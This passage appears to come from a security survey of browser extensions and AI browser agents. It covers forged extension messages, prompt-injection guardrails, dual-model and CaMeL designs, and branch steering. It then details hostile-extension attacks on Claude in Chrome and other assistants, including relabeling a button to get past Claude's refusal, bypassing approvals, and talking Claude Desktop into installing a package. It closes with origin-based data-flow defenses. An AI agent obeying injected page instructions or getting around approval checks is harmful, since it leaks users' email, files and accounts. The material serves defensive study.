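All eight password managers in the study failed at least one of these, and an attacker could have stolen saved passwords from each of them. Google's own Translate extension stored the user's preferred language and later inserted it into a script without checking it, because the user could only choose from a fixed list. A page that had taken over its renderer could change the stored language and so run its own script on other pages the user translated.

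Many cores did not check who had sent a message, and Kim and Lee suspect that their developers had never considered that someone could forge one. Developers who did check often made mistakes, because web addresses have awkward special cases and a tab can move to another site between the check and the action. Browsers also had no simple function for checking whether a sender was trustworthy. Some bugs were in the browsers. In 2023, Chrome and Firefox had not yet fixed a flaw that let a hijacked renderer send messages with a false sender address.

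Kim and Lee mainly conclude that the architecture is not secure by default, because it relies on extension developers who often don't understand browser security and have little incentive to learn. Their results support this well. In 2009, Boodman made developers responsible for validating messages, and 14 years later even companies that sell password managers were failing to do it properly.

Some developers now leave this work to language models, which may not help much. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Takes the Wheel*, had nine models write Chrome extensions from 140 descriptions, and an automated analyzer found vulnerabilities in 18 to 50% of the extensions, depending on the model. The descriptions came from extensions with known vulnerabilities, so they were probably harder than average to implement safely. The models were also old, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet,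 and current ones may do much better.

Kim and Lee proposed taking all three duties away from developers. Their design, FistBump, runs the content script in the extension's own process and leaves only a small proxy in the page. To read a heading or change a button, the content script sends a request to the proxy. The page's renderer no longer has permission to send extension messages or read extension storage, so an attacker who takes it over can't do either.

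FistBump stopped all the attacks that Kim and Lee built, and existing extensions ran on it without modification. The researchers grouped requests to the proxy to save time, but FistBump still slowed extensions that use the page or storage heavily by up to 13%. Messages between an extension's parts became about 87% faster because they no longer had to cross between processes. Other code can now run between two steps of a content script and leave it with inconsistent information, but this did not change the behavior of any extension the researchers tested.

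An attacker could still fake the proxy's replies. Kim and Lee consider this a small risk because the replies contain only data, not code. This argument is good for ordinary extensions but much weaker for agents. A false heading or a fake review is also only data, but the agent passes it to a model that may follow instructions in it.

### Nine agents with the same design

All nine agents that Lee and colleagues studied use a version of Chrome's two-part design. Untrusted renderers draw the pages, and a more trusted process serves as the core.

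Lee and colleagues assume the agent visits a hostile page that has taken over its own renderer. This attack is demanding but realistic. Between January 2023 and December 2025, researchers disclosed at least one Chrome bug every two months, on average, that let an attacker run code in a renderer. With site isolation, the attacker would normally need a second, much rarer bug to reach other websites. An agent makes that second bug unnecessary because it is designed to visit other websites.

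The developers of these agents wrongly assumed that any message containing a user's request must have come from the task panel, where the user types. Content scripts can use the same channel, and eight of the nine agents accepted forged requests from a hijacked renderer. Three of them, Nanobrowser, Eko and BrowserOS, could open addresses, click and type, which let an attacker combine actions into longer tasks. In demonstrations on an older version of Chromium with known bugs, the researchers made one agent copy a paper's abstract from a test conference-submission site and another send a phishing email from the user's Gmail account.

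WebPilot was the only agent that resisted this attack, because it could only read and summarize particular pages, which left little for an attacker to request. Its checks on messages were no better than the other agents'.

The second assumption was that only trusted parts of the agent would read its stored data. All nine agents, including WebPilot, exposed some of this data. Seven exposed the key to the user's account with a model provider, and five exposed past conversations. HARPA AI used a type of storage that content scripts can't open directly, but let them request its contents by message. The browser checks that a renderer requesting stored data has loaded the extension's content script, but the hostile page's renderer passed this check because the agent had loaded its content script there to read the page.

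Lee and colleagues give developers four guidelines:

1. Accept user requests only from the task panel, using the sender's identity that the browser's main process attaches to each message.
2. Block content scripts from the agent's storage, and have the background script give them only entries from a list of harmless ones, such as the color theme.
3. Expose as little information to renderers as possible. Sider, for example, gave content scripts its model-provider key so they could check whether the model was available, which the background script could have done itself.
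4. Make sure that web content does not override the user's request once it reaches the model.

The first three are close to the duties that Kim and Lee described, and agent developers should follow them because they need only small changes to the code. But they rely on every developer getting the checks right, and the first also relies on browsers identifying senders correctly. A redesign can easily undo such work, as happened with BrowserOS. After the researchers reported their findings, its developers replaced the background script with a small server on the user's computer. Lee and colleagues found that a similar attack worked on the new version, and that the hostile page no longer had to take over its renderer first.

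The fourth guideline concerns prompt injection, which doesn't require forged messages. Lee and colleagues built a guardrail against it and tested it on two agents. Each agent has a planner, which decides the next part of the task, and a navigator, which chooses individual clicks and other actions. The guardrail keeps web content away from the planner. A separate model compares each action with the user's request, the plan and the earlier actions, and blocks any action that doesn't match.

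| Agent | Attacks that succeeded without guardrail | With guardrail | Tasks completed without guardrail | With guardrail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowserOS | 89% | 0% | 20% | 14% |
| Nanobrowser | 52% | 0% | 27% | 29% |

In BrowserOS, separating the planner from web content was enough to stop 85 of 100 attacks, and the checking model blocked the other 15. Nanobrowser's planner already worked without the current page's content, so all of Nanobrowser's improvement came from the checking model.

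BrowserOS lost 6 of the 20 tasks it had been able to complete, nearly a third, though Lee and colleagues describe the loss of performance as marginal. The sample of 100 tasks is small, so the true loss is uncertain. The perfect security results also call for some caution, because each attack only tried to make the agent open an address and none was designed to fool the checking model. That model reads the navigator's explanation for each action, which a hostile page may have influenced.

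### Separating the model that reads from the model that acts

A more complete separation keeps the model that chooses actions from reading untrusted text. In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed doing this with two models. The privileged model takes the user's request and has access to tools. The quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools, and the developer should expect it to "go rogue at any moment". Ordinary code, which Willison calls the controller, passes information between them.

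If a user asks for a summary of their latest email, the process goes like this:

1. The privileged model tells the controller to fetch the email. The controller stores the text as a variable and tells the model only the variable's name.
2. The privileged model asks for a summary of that variable. The controller gives the text to the quarantined model and stores the summary as a second variable.
3. The privileged model tells the controller to show the second variable to the user.

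The privileged model never reads the email or the summary. The quarantined model is much like a content script, the privileged model corresponds to an extension's core, and the controller relays messages as the browser's main process does. Willison lets the quarantined model answer the privileged model directly only if it has to choose from a fixed set of categories and the controller checks that its answer is one of them.

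Willison called this solution "pretty bad". It makes assistants more complicated to build and less pleasant to use, and one mistake that leaks untrusted text to the privileged model could undo the protection. The protection is also incomplete. If the user says, "Send Bob the document he requested in our last meeting," the quarantined model has to find Bob's address and the document's name in the meeting notes. Malicious text in the notes can't add a step to the plan, but it might change the address or the document name.

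CaMeL (2025), by researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere, addresses this gap. Nicholas Carlini, who co-wrote the 2012 review, was also one of its authors. Its privileged model writes the whole plan as a short program before any model reads untrusted data. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that the interpreter labels each piece of data with its source and who may read it. Before the program uses a tool, the interpreter checks these labels against a security policy. It could therefore refuse to send a private document to an address that came from a stranger's message.

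According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo and completed about as many tasks as a system without it. AgentDojo is a benchmark of simulated tasks with tools such as email and calendars.

Parker says that both the dual-model pattern and CaMeL partly inspired Chrome's User Alignment Critic, but in Chrome the exposed model does the planning, and the isolated critic only checks metadata about each action. When the critic rejects an action, it gives the planner feedback so that the planner can try something else. After repeated rejections, the planner can return control to the user.

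Chrome's agent can therefore adapt to whatever it finds on a page, while CaMeL's planner has to anticipate it. But if a page fools Chrome's planner, the planner may get several tries at finding an action that the critic will approve. Parker gives no figures for how often the critic succeeds, so it is hard to say how much protection it adds.

### Whether a narrow channel stops influence

These designs rely on restricting what the exposed part can send to the trusted part. If a quarantined model can answer only yes or no, it cannot pass on an instruction to delete the user's email. An attacker may still be able to influence what the agent does by changing that answer.

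Willison describes a design in which an agent looks for this month's invoices and sends them to the accounting department. A separate model reads each file and returns only whether it is relevant. A hostile file can't change where the invoices go, but it may still cause the model to mark it as relevant, and the agent will then send it to accounting.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) tests the idea on agents that control a computer through its screen. The planner never sees the screen, so it writes a plan with branches for the different things that might appear. One quarantined model describes the screen. Another uses that description to answer a yes-or-no question from the plan, such as whether a cookie banner is visible. The interpreter then follows the matching branch.

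A hostile page can't add an action to this plan, but it can affect which of the planned actions the agent takes. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. In one of their tests, an advertisement imitated a cookie notice. The plan included a step for dealing with cookie notices, so the agent clicked the advertisement and went to the attacker's website. The researchers tried checking the screen against the page's underlying code and asking a second model to confirm what the first had seen. Some attacks got past each defense, and broader checks interfered more with harmless tasks.

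CaMeL's data labels are less useful here because the effect of a click depends on what is under the pointer. A policy for an email tool can restrict who receives a message, but the same click might log the user in, delete a file or open a malicious site. Foerster and colleagues left CaMeL's policies out of their system for this reason. Web agents that work by clicking and typing have the same problem, unless the surrounding code can work out what each click will do.

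A narrow channel limits an attacker to the choices that the trusted part offers, which rules out many of the worst attacks. The remaining risk depends on the most harmful of those choices. A false answer about a cookie banner may waste some time or open a bad website, while a false answer about whether an invoice is genuine could lead to a payment. AdBlock's content script could gain all of the core's powers just by sending the name of a function.

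The protection also requires much longer plans, with more branches, for agents that use a screen. In AgentDojo, an average CaMeL plan had about 5 tool calls and 4 branches. Plans for controlling a computer averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, and about half of the steps were fallbacks that the agent did not use on a given run.

Foerster and colleagues report that their system retained up to 57% of the performance of a leading model. This figure is based on 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without the protection, and it counts a task as completed if any of five attempts succeeded. The protected system completed only 28% of the tasks on the first attempt. The lower figure is more relevant to most users, because someone who asks an agent to book a flight doesn't want five attempts at it. The protection added 1.88 times the tokens an unprotected agent uses. A variant that planned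 one step at a time performed about as well but added 29.6 times the unprotected agent's tokens.

Better models should reduce this drawback. Results depended mainly on the planner, and the best of the nine the researchers compared was GPT-5, which is now well behind the leading models. But even a better planner can't write a complete plan in advance if the necessary steps are in the untrusted text. For example, someone who asks an agent to follow the instructions on a help page wants the agent's next steps to come from that page.

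## Agents attacked by other extensions in the same browser

The defenses so far mostly protect an agent from web pages. A hostile extension in the same browser has more access than a web page, because the user has installed it and the browser has given it permission to change pages. In 2026, researchers showed that such an extension could misuse AI assistants from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Opera and Perplexity. In each case, the assistant accepted commands from a web page that the extension could change.

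### Isolation between extensions

Isolated worlds keep a page from tampering with an extension. Browsers separately isolate extensions from each other, which keeps one extension from calling another's functions, reading its storage or using its permissions.

Old Firefox extensions had no such protection. They ran in one shared space, where any of them could find and call functions that the others had defined. *CrossFire* (Buyukkayhan, Onarlioglu and colleagues, 2016) showed how a hostile extension could exploit this. For example, it could download files by calling an honest extension's download function instead of the browser's own.

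Borrowing another extension's functions mainly helped an attacker avoid detection, since old Firefox extensions already had the user's full privileges. Firefox relied on people to review extensions by hand, and a hostile extension that borrowed its sensitive functions contained few suspicious calls for them to notice. The researchers built a tool that searches extensions for functions that others could misuse, then generates an attack, or a template for one, to confirm the flaw. They examined the ten most popular Firefox extensions and a random sample from the top 2,000, and found numerous exploitable flaws in extensions with millions of users. A case study suggested that such hostile extensions could get past reviewers, though the researchers call that evidence anecdotal.

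Firefox dropped these extensions in November 2017 in favor of WebExtensions, which follow Chrome's design. Each WebExtension has its own core, its own storage and its own isolated world inside each page. An extension can no longer call another's functions directly. It can send the other extension a message, but the recipient's developer decides whether to accept it.

However, two extensions with permission for the same page can still both read and change its contents, and the page has no record of which one wrote a particular heading or button. Chrome also lets developers run a content script in the page's own JavaScript environment instead of an isolated world. Anything that listens to the page then can't easily distinguish that script from the site's own code.

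### Why agents brought the problem back

Shared pages matter more for agents than for most extensions because an agent reads pages to decide what to do and may also receive the user's instructions through a page, usually on the vendor's own website.

A hostile extension can add text to a page the agent reads, or change the label on a button. This is much like an attack by the page's author, except that the usual advice to keep the agent on trustworthy sites doesn't help, because the extension can change pages on any site where it has permission to run, including the user's bank.

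A malicious extension can also change the user's instructions to an agent. LayerX's *A New Vector for Prompt Injection Attacks* explains that the box where a user types a prompt is normally part of the web page, so an extension that can run scripts on that page can read the prompt or write its own. LayerX, a browser security company, says it tested this on all the leading commercial models, and demonstrated it on ChatGPT and Gemini. The attack is more serious when the instructions go to an agent that can act on other sites.

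Some extensions deceive the user instead of attacking the agent. Kaspersky's *AI sidebar spoofing* describes extensions that draw a fake assistant panel, pass the user's questions to a real model and usually show its answers unchanged. On topics the attacker has chosen, they show malicious links or instructions instead. The real agent's developers can do little about this in their own code.

### Claude in Chrome

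Anthropic's extension accepted some instructions from web pages so that new users could try a demonstration task. In December 2025, the security company Koi reported that the extension accepted these instructions from any subdomain of claude.ai. One subdomain hosted CAPTCHA tests from an outside supplier, Arkose Labs, and an outdated copy of a test had a bug that let other websites run scripts there. Koi's *ShadowPrompt* explains that any website could therefore give Claude instructions as if the user had typed them. The extension had more than 3 million users.

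Anthropic confirmed the flaw within a day, and on January 15, 2026 it restricted the extension to the exact address claude.ai. Koi verified three days later that its attack no longer worked, and Arkose Labs fixed its own bug in February.

The new rule checked which site a message came from, but not whose script on that site sent it. LayerX found that another extension could run a script on claude.ai and give Claude orders through it. LayerX reported the flaw, now known as ClaudeBleed, on April 27. Its test extension got Claude to share a private Google Drive file with an outsider, copy code from a private GitHub repository, and email a summary of the user's last five messages to someone else, then delete the sent email.

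LayerX says the extension needed no permissions. Its permission list was empty, but its manifest still had to name claude.ai as a site where its script would run.

Claude consistently refused some requests, such as sharing an organization's file. LayerX got around this by relabeling the sharing button to seem harmless. In CyberScoop's *Flaw in Claude’s Chrome extension*, Ax Sharma of Manifold Security called this manipulation the most sophisticated part of the attack because it made the agent's actions look legitimate to the agent itself.

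Anthropic replied on April 28 that it already knew about the flaw and that an upcoming release would remove the code that accepted the messages. According to LayerX, the May 6 release kept that code and added approval steps. aicentral reports in *Open Sesame!* that LayerX got past the approval steps within three hours by starting Claude in a mode that acts without asking. Anthropic did not respond to CyberScoop's request for comment.

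The Hacker News (2026) reports that by late May Anthropic had also stopped pages from sending Claude their own text and let them choose only from nine fixed tasks. But three of those tasks read the user's Gmail, calendar or latest Google Doc, and Manifold found that another extension could start them with a fake click on claude.ai. Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026) notes that the change had restricted the possible requests but not who could make them. By default, the user still had to approve the task before Claude read anything, but if the user had turned approvals off, the task ran immediately.

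Anthropic closed Manifold's report because it was already tracking the underlying problem under ClaudeBleed, which it said "remains open pending a complete fix". It then marked the internal report for that fix as resolved before June 9. The Hacker News unpacked version 1.0.80, updated on July 7, and found that it still had the same weakness. Anthropic had published no advisory by July 14.

Borah (2026) wrote in *Top 6 Claude in Chrome Security Risks to Model* in September that the Koi and LayerX bugs were both closed. That seems well supported for the Koi bug. For the LayerX bug, Borah names only May's partial fix, so the July inspection is better evidence of its status, although Anthropic may have fixed the flaw since then.

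### BragJack

Later in September, Gal Weizman of Forever Security published BragJack, a set of similar attacks on five products. The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* (2026) describes the products' shared design. One part of the assistant sits inside the browser, where it can see pages or take actions, and a model on the vendor's servers directs it. The part in the browser accepts commands only from a particular page on the vendor's website, which is on gemini.google.com for Chrome and perplexity.ai for Comet.

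Weizman's extension inserted its own code into that page. It needed two common permissions, one to change web pages, as ad blockers do, and one to change the browser's network traffic. What it gained depended on the product.

| Product | What the extension gained | Bounty | Public vulnerability record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome (Gemini Live) | Local files, camera and microphone, screenshots, browser profile | $7,000 | Severity 8.8 out of 10, fixed January 2026 |
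| Comet | Control of the agent, local files, screenshots, browser profile and history | $7,000 | None |
| Edge | Control of the agent | $5,000 | Severity 4.2 out of 10, fixed July 2026 |
| Opera Neon | Control of the agent | $900 | None |
| Claude in Chrome | Control of the agent | $600 | None |

The results for Comet, Opera Neon and Claude come from Forever Security's own account. All five attacks were demonstrations, and the researchers did not see anyone using them against real users.

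The Chrome flaw has a much higher severity score than the Edge flaw, even though the extension could not control Chrome's agent. The extension could still use the privileges Google had given the assistant's panel, including access to the camera and the user's files. Unit 42, the research group at Palo Alto Networks, warns more generally that an attacker who reaches a highly privileged assistant may be able to command the browser itself.

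Google and Microsoft have an advantage in fixing these flaws because, as browser makers, they can change which pages and panels other extensions may access. Anthropic's product is an extension, so Anthropic can't stop Chrome from letting another extension run on claude.ai. It can only change how much its own extension trusts input from that site.

### Whether the user has already lost

A threat model defines which attackers a system is meant to withstand. Extension researchers have often left hostile extensions out of theirs, as Carlini and colleagues did in 2012. An agent's vendor could reasonably do the same, because an extension with access to every site can already read the user's email and act through their logins. On this view, the agent adds little to the harm a hostile extension can do.

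Vendors have not always acted as if they believed this. Google and Microsoft fixed the flaws that Weizman reported, and Forever Security says all five companies paid for the findings. Manifold had also reported that Claude's side panel would start with approvals off if an option in its own address was set that way. Anthropic made the narrower argument that only its extension sets that option, for tasks the user has already told it to run unattended. Manifold accepts that outsiders had no direct way to set it, but worries that a future bug could give them one. That worry seems reasonable, since LayerX had found a way to start an unapproved session from outside weeks earlier.

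The main problem with the "already lost" argument is that it treats all hostile extensions as equally powerful. It works fairly well for an extension that can read and change every site. But LayerX's extension only needed to run on claude.ai to give Claude instructions, and through Claude it reached Gmail, Google Drive and GitHub. In Chrome, Weizman's extension reached the camera and local files, even though permission to change web pages doesn't give access to either.

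The clearest example is an attack on Claude Dispatch, a feature for sending work from a phone or browser to Claude Desktop, an agent that can run commands on the user's computer. In November 2026, Weizman's *ThisBash Escape* showed that an extension controlling claude.ai could also send work to Claude Desktop. Claude did not immediately install an unfamiliar software package, but did so after receiving a reassuring message written as if by the user. The attack clicked the approval buttons automatically. The package only opened the calculator, but this showed that the attacker could run programs outside the browser.

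Weizman agrees that a malicious extension is "already a serious compromise" without any agent. But the extension in this attack stayed within its browser permissions and got the agent to run commands that it could not run itself. Those commands could even run on a different computer, so an extension in someone's home browser could reach their work laptop if both were signed in to the same Claude account.

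Anthropic accepted the report as valid and planned to retire Dispatch around the end of October. Weizman says two other features, Claude Code Remote Control and Claude Cowork sessions, allow the same attack.

The user also may not have made an informed choice to install the extension. Kaspersky considers it highly likely that people will install malicious extensions that fake a sidebar. Microsoft found that agentic browsers had themselves downloaded malicious look-alikes of AI extensions without the user's explicit approval, apparently because the names and descriptions were convincing.

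The reply to the vendors is stronger overall. Once installed, a hostile extension can abuse whatever its permissions cover, which may be a great deal, but that doesn't justify giving it the agent's powers as well.

### Bugs and remaining authority

Borah, who works for the security company Akto, argues that companies approving browser agents confuse bugs, which vendors can fix, with the authority an agent has while it works, which no patch removes. The distinction is useful, but Borah goes too far in saying that the 2026 patches brought "no reduction in exposure". Before January, any website could send Claude orders that appeared to come from the user. Afterward, the known ways of doing this required a hostile extension, and from May the page could request only fixed tasks. The fixes to Chrome and Edge also closed known routes into those browsers' assistants. But the patches didn't stop prompt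 injection, which doesn't require a hostile extension. Borah cites a 2026 attack in which a request to summarize an inbox led Claude in Chrome to leak the user's email and share their Google Drive.

Stopping an agent from taking orders from a website is harder, because some features depend on those orders. LayerX recommends signed requests, a list of trusted extensions instead of trusted sites, and approvals that apply to only one action. Signed requests may not help much if the page holds the signing key, since an extension running as part of the page could probably use the key too. Accepting orders only from the agent's own panel, as Lee and colleagues recommend, would be safer. LayerX notes that an ordinary extension cannot directly click or type in Claude's panel.

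Even then, the agent would still read pages that other extensions can change, and would be signed in to the user's accounts. Borah advises keeping email, cloud administration and source code out of the browser profile where the agent works. Each profile has its own logins and extensions, so the user can also leave all other extensions out of the agent's profile. This should stop most of the attacks in this section, but it is not enough for someone who uses the same Claude account elsewhere. In the Dispatch attack, the hostile extension only needed access to claude.ai in one signed-in browser, which could be on another computer.

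## Origin boundaries and the flow of data between sites

Keeping an agent in its own browser profile limits which accounts it can reach, but not what it does with data it has read. Suppose a user wants an agent to find an order number in their email and enter it on a courier's website. The agent needs access to both sites, and the profile does not stop it from entering the rest of the email too.

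Preventing this requires both access control, which limits the sites a program may read or change, and flow control, which limits where the data it has read may go. An extension's manifest provides only access control. It can list a mail site and a courier's site, but it can't require text from the mail site to stay there.

### Why agents move more data than extensions

Some extensions, such as password managers, regularly use their exemption from the same-origin policy to carry data between sites. Many others don't, such as ad blockers, which hide parts of a page, and mail checkers, which show the number of unread messages. Heule, Rifkin and colleagues wrote in *The Most Dangerous Code in the Browser* (2015) that many extensions read sensitive data to provide a feature but never pass it on unless the user wants them to.

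Moving data between sites is often an agent's whole task. The same-origin policy has always let people copy text from one site and paste it into another, and users now ask agents to do this for them. An agent also keeps a history of what it has seen and done, so text from one site is still in the model's input when the agent starts typing on the next.

An agent can leak data between sites even without an attacker. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a page that contains a frame, a smaller page embedded from another site. The user asks the agent to summarize the page and put the summary in a text box. If the agent includes the frame's contents, the outer page receives data that the same-origin policy would have kept from its scripts.

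An attacker can cause the same leak deliberately. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, tested seven browser agents in January and February 2026. They got ChatGPT Atlas to copy a frame's contents into a form on the attacking page. Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet gave their agents enough access for the same attack to work if a prompt injection succeeded. With that much access, the same-origin policy protected data only as well as the agent resisted prompt injection. The attack works only if the sensitive site lets other sites embed its pages. The agents in Brave, Edge and Firefox could do less, and Roesner and Kohlbrenner judged them safer.

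### The 2015 proposal to track data in extensions

Heule and colleagues thought Chrome's designers were wrong to assume that extension authors were honest, since strangers write extensions just as they write web pages. In April 2015, they checked the 500 most popular Chrome extensions and found that over 71% asked for enough access to trigger the warning that an extension could read and change the user's data on all websites, as did 88% of the top 50. They did not check how many of these extensions needed the access, but any of them could have leaked data from any site.

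Their alternative was to let extensions read sensitive data freely and restrict what they could do afterward. When an extension read a page, the browser would mark, or "taint", the running extension with that page's origin. From then on, the extension could communicate only with origins that the taint allowed. A Gmail checker could fetch the user's mail and show the number of unread messages, but after that it could not contact an attacker's server. The user would not need to trust the extension's author or approve any permissions.

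An extension can leak data by changing a page, for example by adding an image that the page loads from an outside server. Heule and colleagues therefore wanted extensions to write to a separate copy of the page's contents. The user would see a single page, but anything the extension added would load under the extension's own restrictions.

Some extensions have to send data elsewhere to be useful. The researchers' example is Evernote's web clipper, which might save a recipe from a cooking site to evernote.com. They noticed that this kind of sharing usually follows a click, so they proposed a "Share with…" menu controlled by the browser. The user would select the recipe and choose the extension, and the browser would give it only the selected text.

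Two harder cases required separate arrangements. A password manager could store and synchronize passwords that the browser had encrypted, but reading a password would taint the manager. An extension that fetched every image linked from a page, without waiting for a click, would have to ask the user for permission to see the page's links.

Browser makers did not adopt the design. The proposal's own limits suggest some likely reasons, though the makers may have had others:

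- It was a preliminary design in a position paper, with no test of how many existing extensions would still work.
- Developers would have had to rewrite extensions that read pages and contact outside servers.
- The browser would have treated everything on a page as sensitive, so reading a public recipe would have restricted an extension as much as reading a bank statement.
- Exceptions would have brought back permission requests, which the researchers thought users had already learned to accept without much thought.

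The proposal seems better suited to extensions than to agents. A mail checker can do its whole job while confined to Gmail, but an agent confined to the first site it reads can't do much of what people want.

### Trail of Bits' rule for agents

In January 2026, the security company Trail of Bits proposed a similar restriction for agents in *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*. It had found exploitable flaws in several agentic browsers, which it did not name because the vendors declined to coordinate disclosure.

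Its threat model divides an agent's surroundings into four trust zones. The chat context holds the conversation, the agent's history and its local state. Third-party servers run the model. Browsing origins are the sites the user visits, each a separate zone with its own private data. The external network is everything else online, including attackers' websites and documents.

Each tool the agent has can move data between these zones, and Trail of Bits names four ways in which this can go wrong.

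| Violation | Movement of data | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Injection | From the external network into the chat context | The agent reads an attacker's web page or PDF |
| Context in | From a browsing origin into the chat context | The agent reads the user's private messages, which may then go to the model provider |
| Reverse context in | From the chat context into a browsing origin | The agent logs the user in to an account or adds a page to their history |
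| Context out | From the chat context to the external network | The agent makes a web request that contains something from the conversation |

Most of these movements are part of an agent's normal work, so the danger usually comes from combining them. An injection by itself can make the agent give the user false information. If the agent can also send data out, the attacker can steal the conversation. If it can read the user's accounts as well, the attacker can steal the data in them.

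Trail of Bits compares these attacks to older ones, likening injection to cross-site scripting, as Iqbal also does, and the theft of data from the user's other accounts to cross-site request forgery. The second comparison understates the problem, because the same-origin policy usually stops the hostile page from reading the reply in ordinary request forgery, but an agent reads the reply and may pass it on.

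The company's main long-term recommendation is to extend the same-origin policy to agents. The agent would keep a list of the origins of every page and attachment loaded into the conversation, counting each file as a separate origin. The length of the list would determine which requests it could make:

- With no origins on the list, the agent can make any request.
- With one origin, it can make requests only to that origin.
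- With several origins, it can make no requests, because nobody can tell which one influenced the model's output.

Ordinary code can easily enforce this rule, and it doesn't depend on the model noticing an attack. It would stop a hostile page from sending the agent to the user's email and stop an agent that had read the email from contacting an attacker's site.

But the rule is so restrictive that an agent could not compare prices at two shops. Because the results of a web search come from several origins, Trail of Bits would also treat the search itself that way and allow one only at the start of a conversation. Read literally, this means an agent could search the web but not open any of the results.

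The rule also doesn't protect data within a single site. In one of the company's tests, a malicious Instagram message got the agent to collect the user's contact names or parts of other messages. One way to get this data out was through Instagram's own chat, which the rule would permit because everything stayed on one origin.

As a short-term form of access control, Trail of Bits recommends running the agent's tools in a separate browser without the user's logins. Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues (2025) explain in *Mind the Web* that agents built as extensions inherit the user's logged-in sessions, while agents that start a clean browser or run on a remote computer begin without them. The user can still log in when a task requires it. This takes some effort, but an agent looking up a recipe doesn't also have access to the user's email.

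### Asking the user before data crosses

Wang and colleagues use a less restrictive rule in their system, SOPGuard. It labels everything the agent reads with its origin and carries those labels over to whatever the model writes. Before the agent enters text on a page, SOPGuard compares the text's labels with the page's origin. If they differ, it stops and asks the user.

When built into BrowserOS, SOPGuard reduced the rate of unauthorized transfers to zero on test pages representing 50 combinations of source and destination, such as a page with payment details followed by a public forum. It increased running time by 2 to 6%, and the agent completed about as many ordinary tasks as without it.

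The zero mostly shows that the labels worked, because the system asked the user about every transfer between origins that it detected. SOPGuard can't distinguish harmless transfers from harmful ones, so the user must decide each time. Someone who uses an agent mainly to move information between sites will see many of these questions.

### Chrome's Agent Origin Sets

Google wants Chrome's agent to work across sites without asking about each transfer. Parker describes a design called Agent Origin Sets, in which Chrome keeps two lists of origins for each task. The agent can read from origins on the read-only list, and can read, click and type on origins on the read-writable list.

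A gating function decides whether each origin the planning model proposes is relevant to the task. The function receives no untrusted web content, so a hostile page can't give it instructions directly. If a page contains a frame from an origin on neither list, such as an advertisement, Chrome leaves the frame out of the model's input. Roesner and Kohlbrenner's attack would then fail unless the gating function had approved both sites.

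An agent can also leak data through a web address, since the address can contain private information. Chrome therefore uses a fixed check that allows an address written by the model only if it is already known and public. A variant of the User Alignment Critic checks whether a new origin is relevant before the agent goes there.

The two lists control access well but data flow only loosely. Data from any origin on either list can go to any origin on the read-writable list. If a task requires reading email and filling in a form on another site, the lists cannot allow an order number through while blocking the rest of the inbox. The design also depends on a model correctly judging which sites are relevant to the task, although a mistake would usually expose one extra site rather than all of them.

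Parker said in December 2025 that the first version would track only the read-writable set. Google does not seem to have announced the rest of the design since. In January 2026, *Q4 2025 Summary from Chrome Security* (Bawa, 2026) described the agent's defenses as still in development. By April, Google had launched the agent, called auto browse, and was adjusting its defenses based on real use, according to Bawa's *Q1 2026 Summary from Chrome Security*. In August, *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026) said that Chrome limits the agent to origins relevant to its task, but did not mention separate lists.

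Source code from Chromium (2025), the open-source project behind Chrome, provides more detail. In one version, the check on the agent's movement between origins is on by default, and Chrome asks the user before the agent opens a sensitive site. The part that would confirm every move to a new origin is off by default. Chromium's record of a task has a place for added writable origins but none for read-only ones. Google can change such defaults remotely, and the code may have changed since, so it is not certain evidence of what users have now.

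Roesner and Kohlbrenner's results also suggest that Chrome was not yet hiding unrelated frames from the model in the setup they tested, since Chrome with Gemini met the conditions for their attack in early 2026. The public evidence therefore indicates that Google has shipped some origin checks, but not that it has shipped the full design.

### Labels for parts of a page

All of these designs use the origin as the unit of protection. In *SPIDES*, Zverev, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue that this is the wrong unit for agents, and give two cases from their tests to show why.

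In the first case, a user wanted to know whether a discount on a speaker was genuine, so the agent had to take the product's name from a deal site and look up its usual price on another. This was harmless, but SOPGuard prompted for approval in all 25 runs. In the second case, a malicious message on a social network contained instructions for the agent to copy the user's private recovery email address into their public profile. SOPGuard never prompted for approval because the message, the address and the profile were all on one origin, and the attack succeeded in all 25 runs.

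SPIDES, published in October 2026, gives each element of a page two labels. The integrity label records whether the site's operator vouches for the element, and the confidentiality label lists who may read it. On a shop's page, the product name and a customer's review would both be public, but only the name would be trusted. The user's saved card number would be trusted, but only the user and the shop could read it.

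The site's operator has to supply the labels, because the browser can't tell a review from a product description. The user keeps a list of sites whose operators they trust to label content. SPIDES treats everything from other sites as untrusted and public.

The system then works as follows:

1. Following Willison's dual-model pattern, the agent scaffold replaces untrusted and confidential text with variables, which the main model can pass to a quarantined model.
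2. The main model can also ask to see what is in a variable. If it does, its whole context takes on that text's restrictions. These never loosen during the task.
3. Before each action, the scaffold checks the labels against two rules. If the action fails the check, the scaffold asks the user.

The first rule is that no untrusted text may have influenced the action, and the second is that the destination must be allowed to read all the data involved. Clicking, submitting a form or opening a page on a trusted site must satisfy the first rule, because the user may have an account there. Typing without submitting, or acting on a site that isn't on the trusted list, must satisfy only one of the two. SPIDES never lets the agent run its own code in the browser, because nobody could tell in advance what the code would do.

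Allowing either rule makes SPIDES more useful but leaves a gap. If no untrusted text has reached the model, the agent may type private data into any site, on the grounds that an attacker can't have caused the transfer. But the model could still make a mistake, such as including private details in a summary, and SPIDES would not stop it. SOPGuard would ask the user first if the details came from another origin.

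Zverev and colleagues tested SPIDES on 28 linked websites that they had built and labeled. They used 56 attacks and 56 ordinary tasks, 22 of which moved data between origins. They tested each model five times. SPIDES stopped every attack, and the table gives the other main results.

| Model | Tasks completed, no defense | Tasks completed, SOPGuard | Tasks completed, SPIDES | Attacks that succeeded, no defense | Attacks that succeeded, SOPGuard |
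|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91% | 93% | 86% | 96% | 58% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 88% | 86% | 77% | 95% | 58% |
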